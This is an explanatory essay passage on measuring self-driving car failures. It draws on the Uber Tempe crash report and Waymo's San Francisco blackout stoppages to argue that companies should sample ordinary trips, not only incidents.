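The Tempe report is excellent evidence of how one failure happened. Uber gave the investigators a log of each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, and they could use it to explain her death by a rule that discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed. Nobody had to guess in advance which surprises to include. But incident reports are written only after failures, so they don't cover the drives that went well.

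That makes it hard to say how dangerous the rule was. Suppose Uber's software had repeatedly reclassified a person in the road on 5 of its 50,000 runs of the route. Then one in five of those runs ended in a death, and the rule was extraordinarily dangerous. If it had done so on 5,000 runs, one in 5,000 ended in a death, and on almost all of them something else, perhaps an alert operator or a pedestrian who waited, prevented a crash. The figures of 5 and 5,000 are invented, and the report is consistent with either.

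Uber's earlier incidents gave little warning. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. In two, a passer-by had vandalised it. In the remaining two, the test car had hit something, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. Someone using these incidents to decide what to fix would have worried about rear-end collisions. The operator's record also gave little warning. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received a performance award, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of her at work.

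The failures in San Francisco are hard to count. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says this is an undercount because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo at first refused to give the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the total three weeks later, but at the hearing in March it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

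Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate, because many of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how well the software coped either, because Waymo hasn't said how many of them needed a human's approval. If one in a hundred did, the software was coping well and the company needed only a few more reviewers, but if half did, the cars were depending on people far more than it appeared from their record.

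Companies could answer such questions by examining a random sample of ordinary trips, including those on which nobody complained or asked for help. Uber could have counted how often the software reclassified a person crossing the road, and checked whether its predictions then matched where the person went. The operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, so Uber would have had plenty of cases to examine before anyone was hurt.
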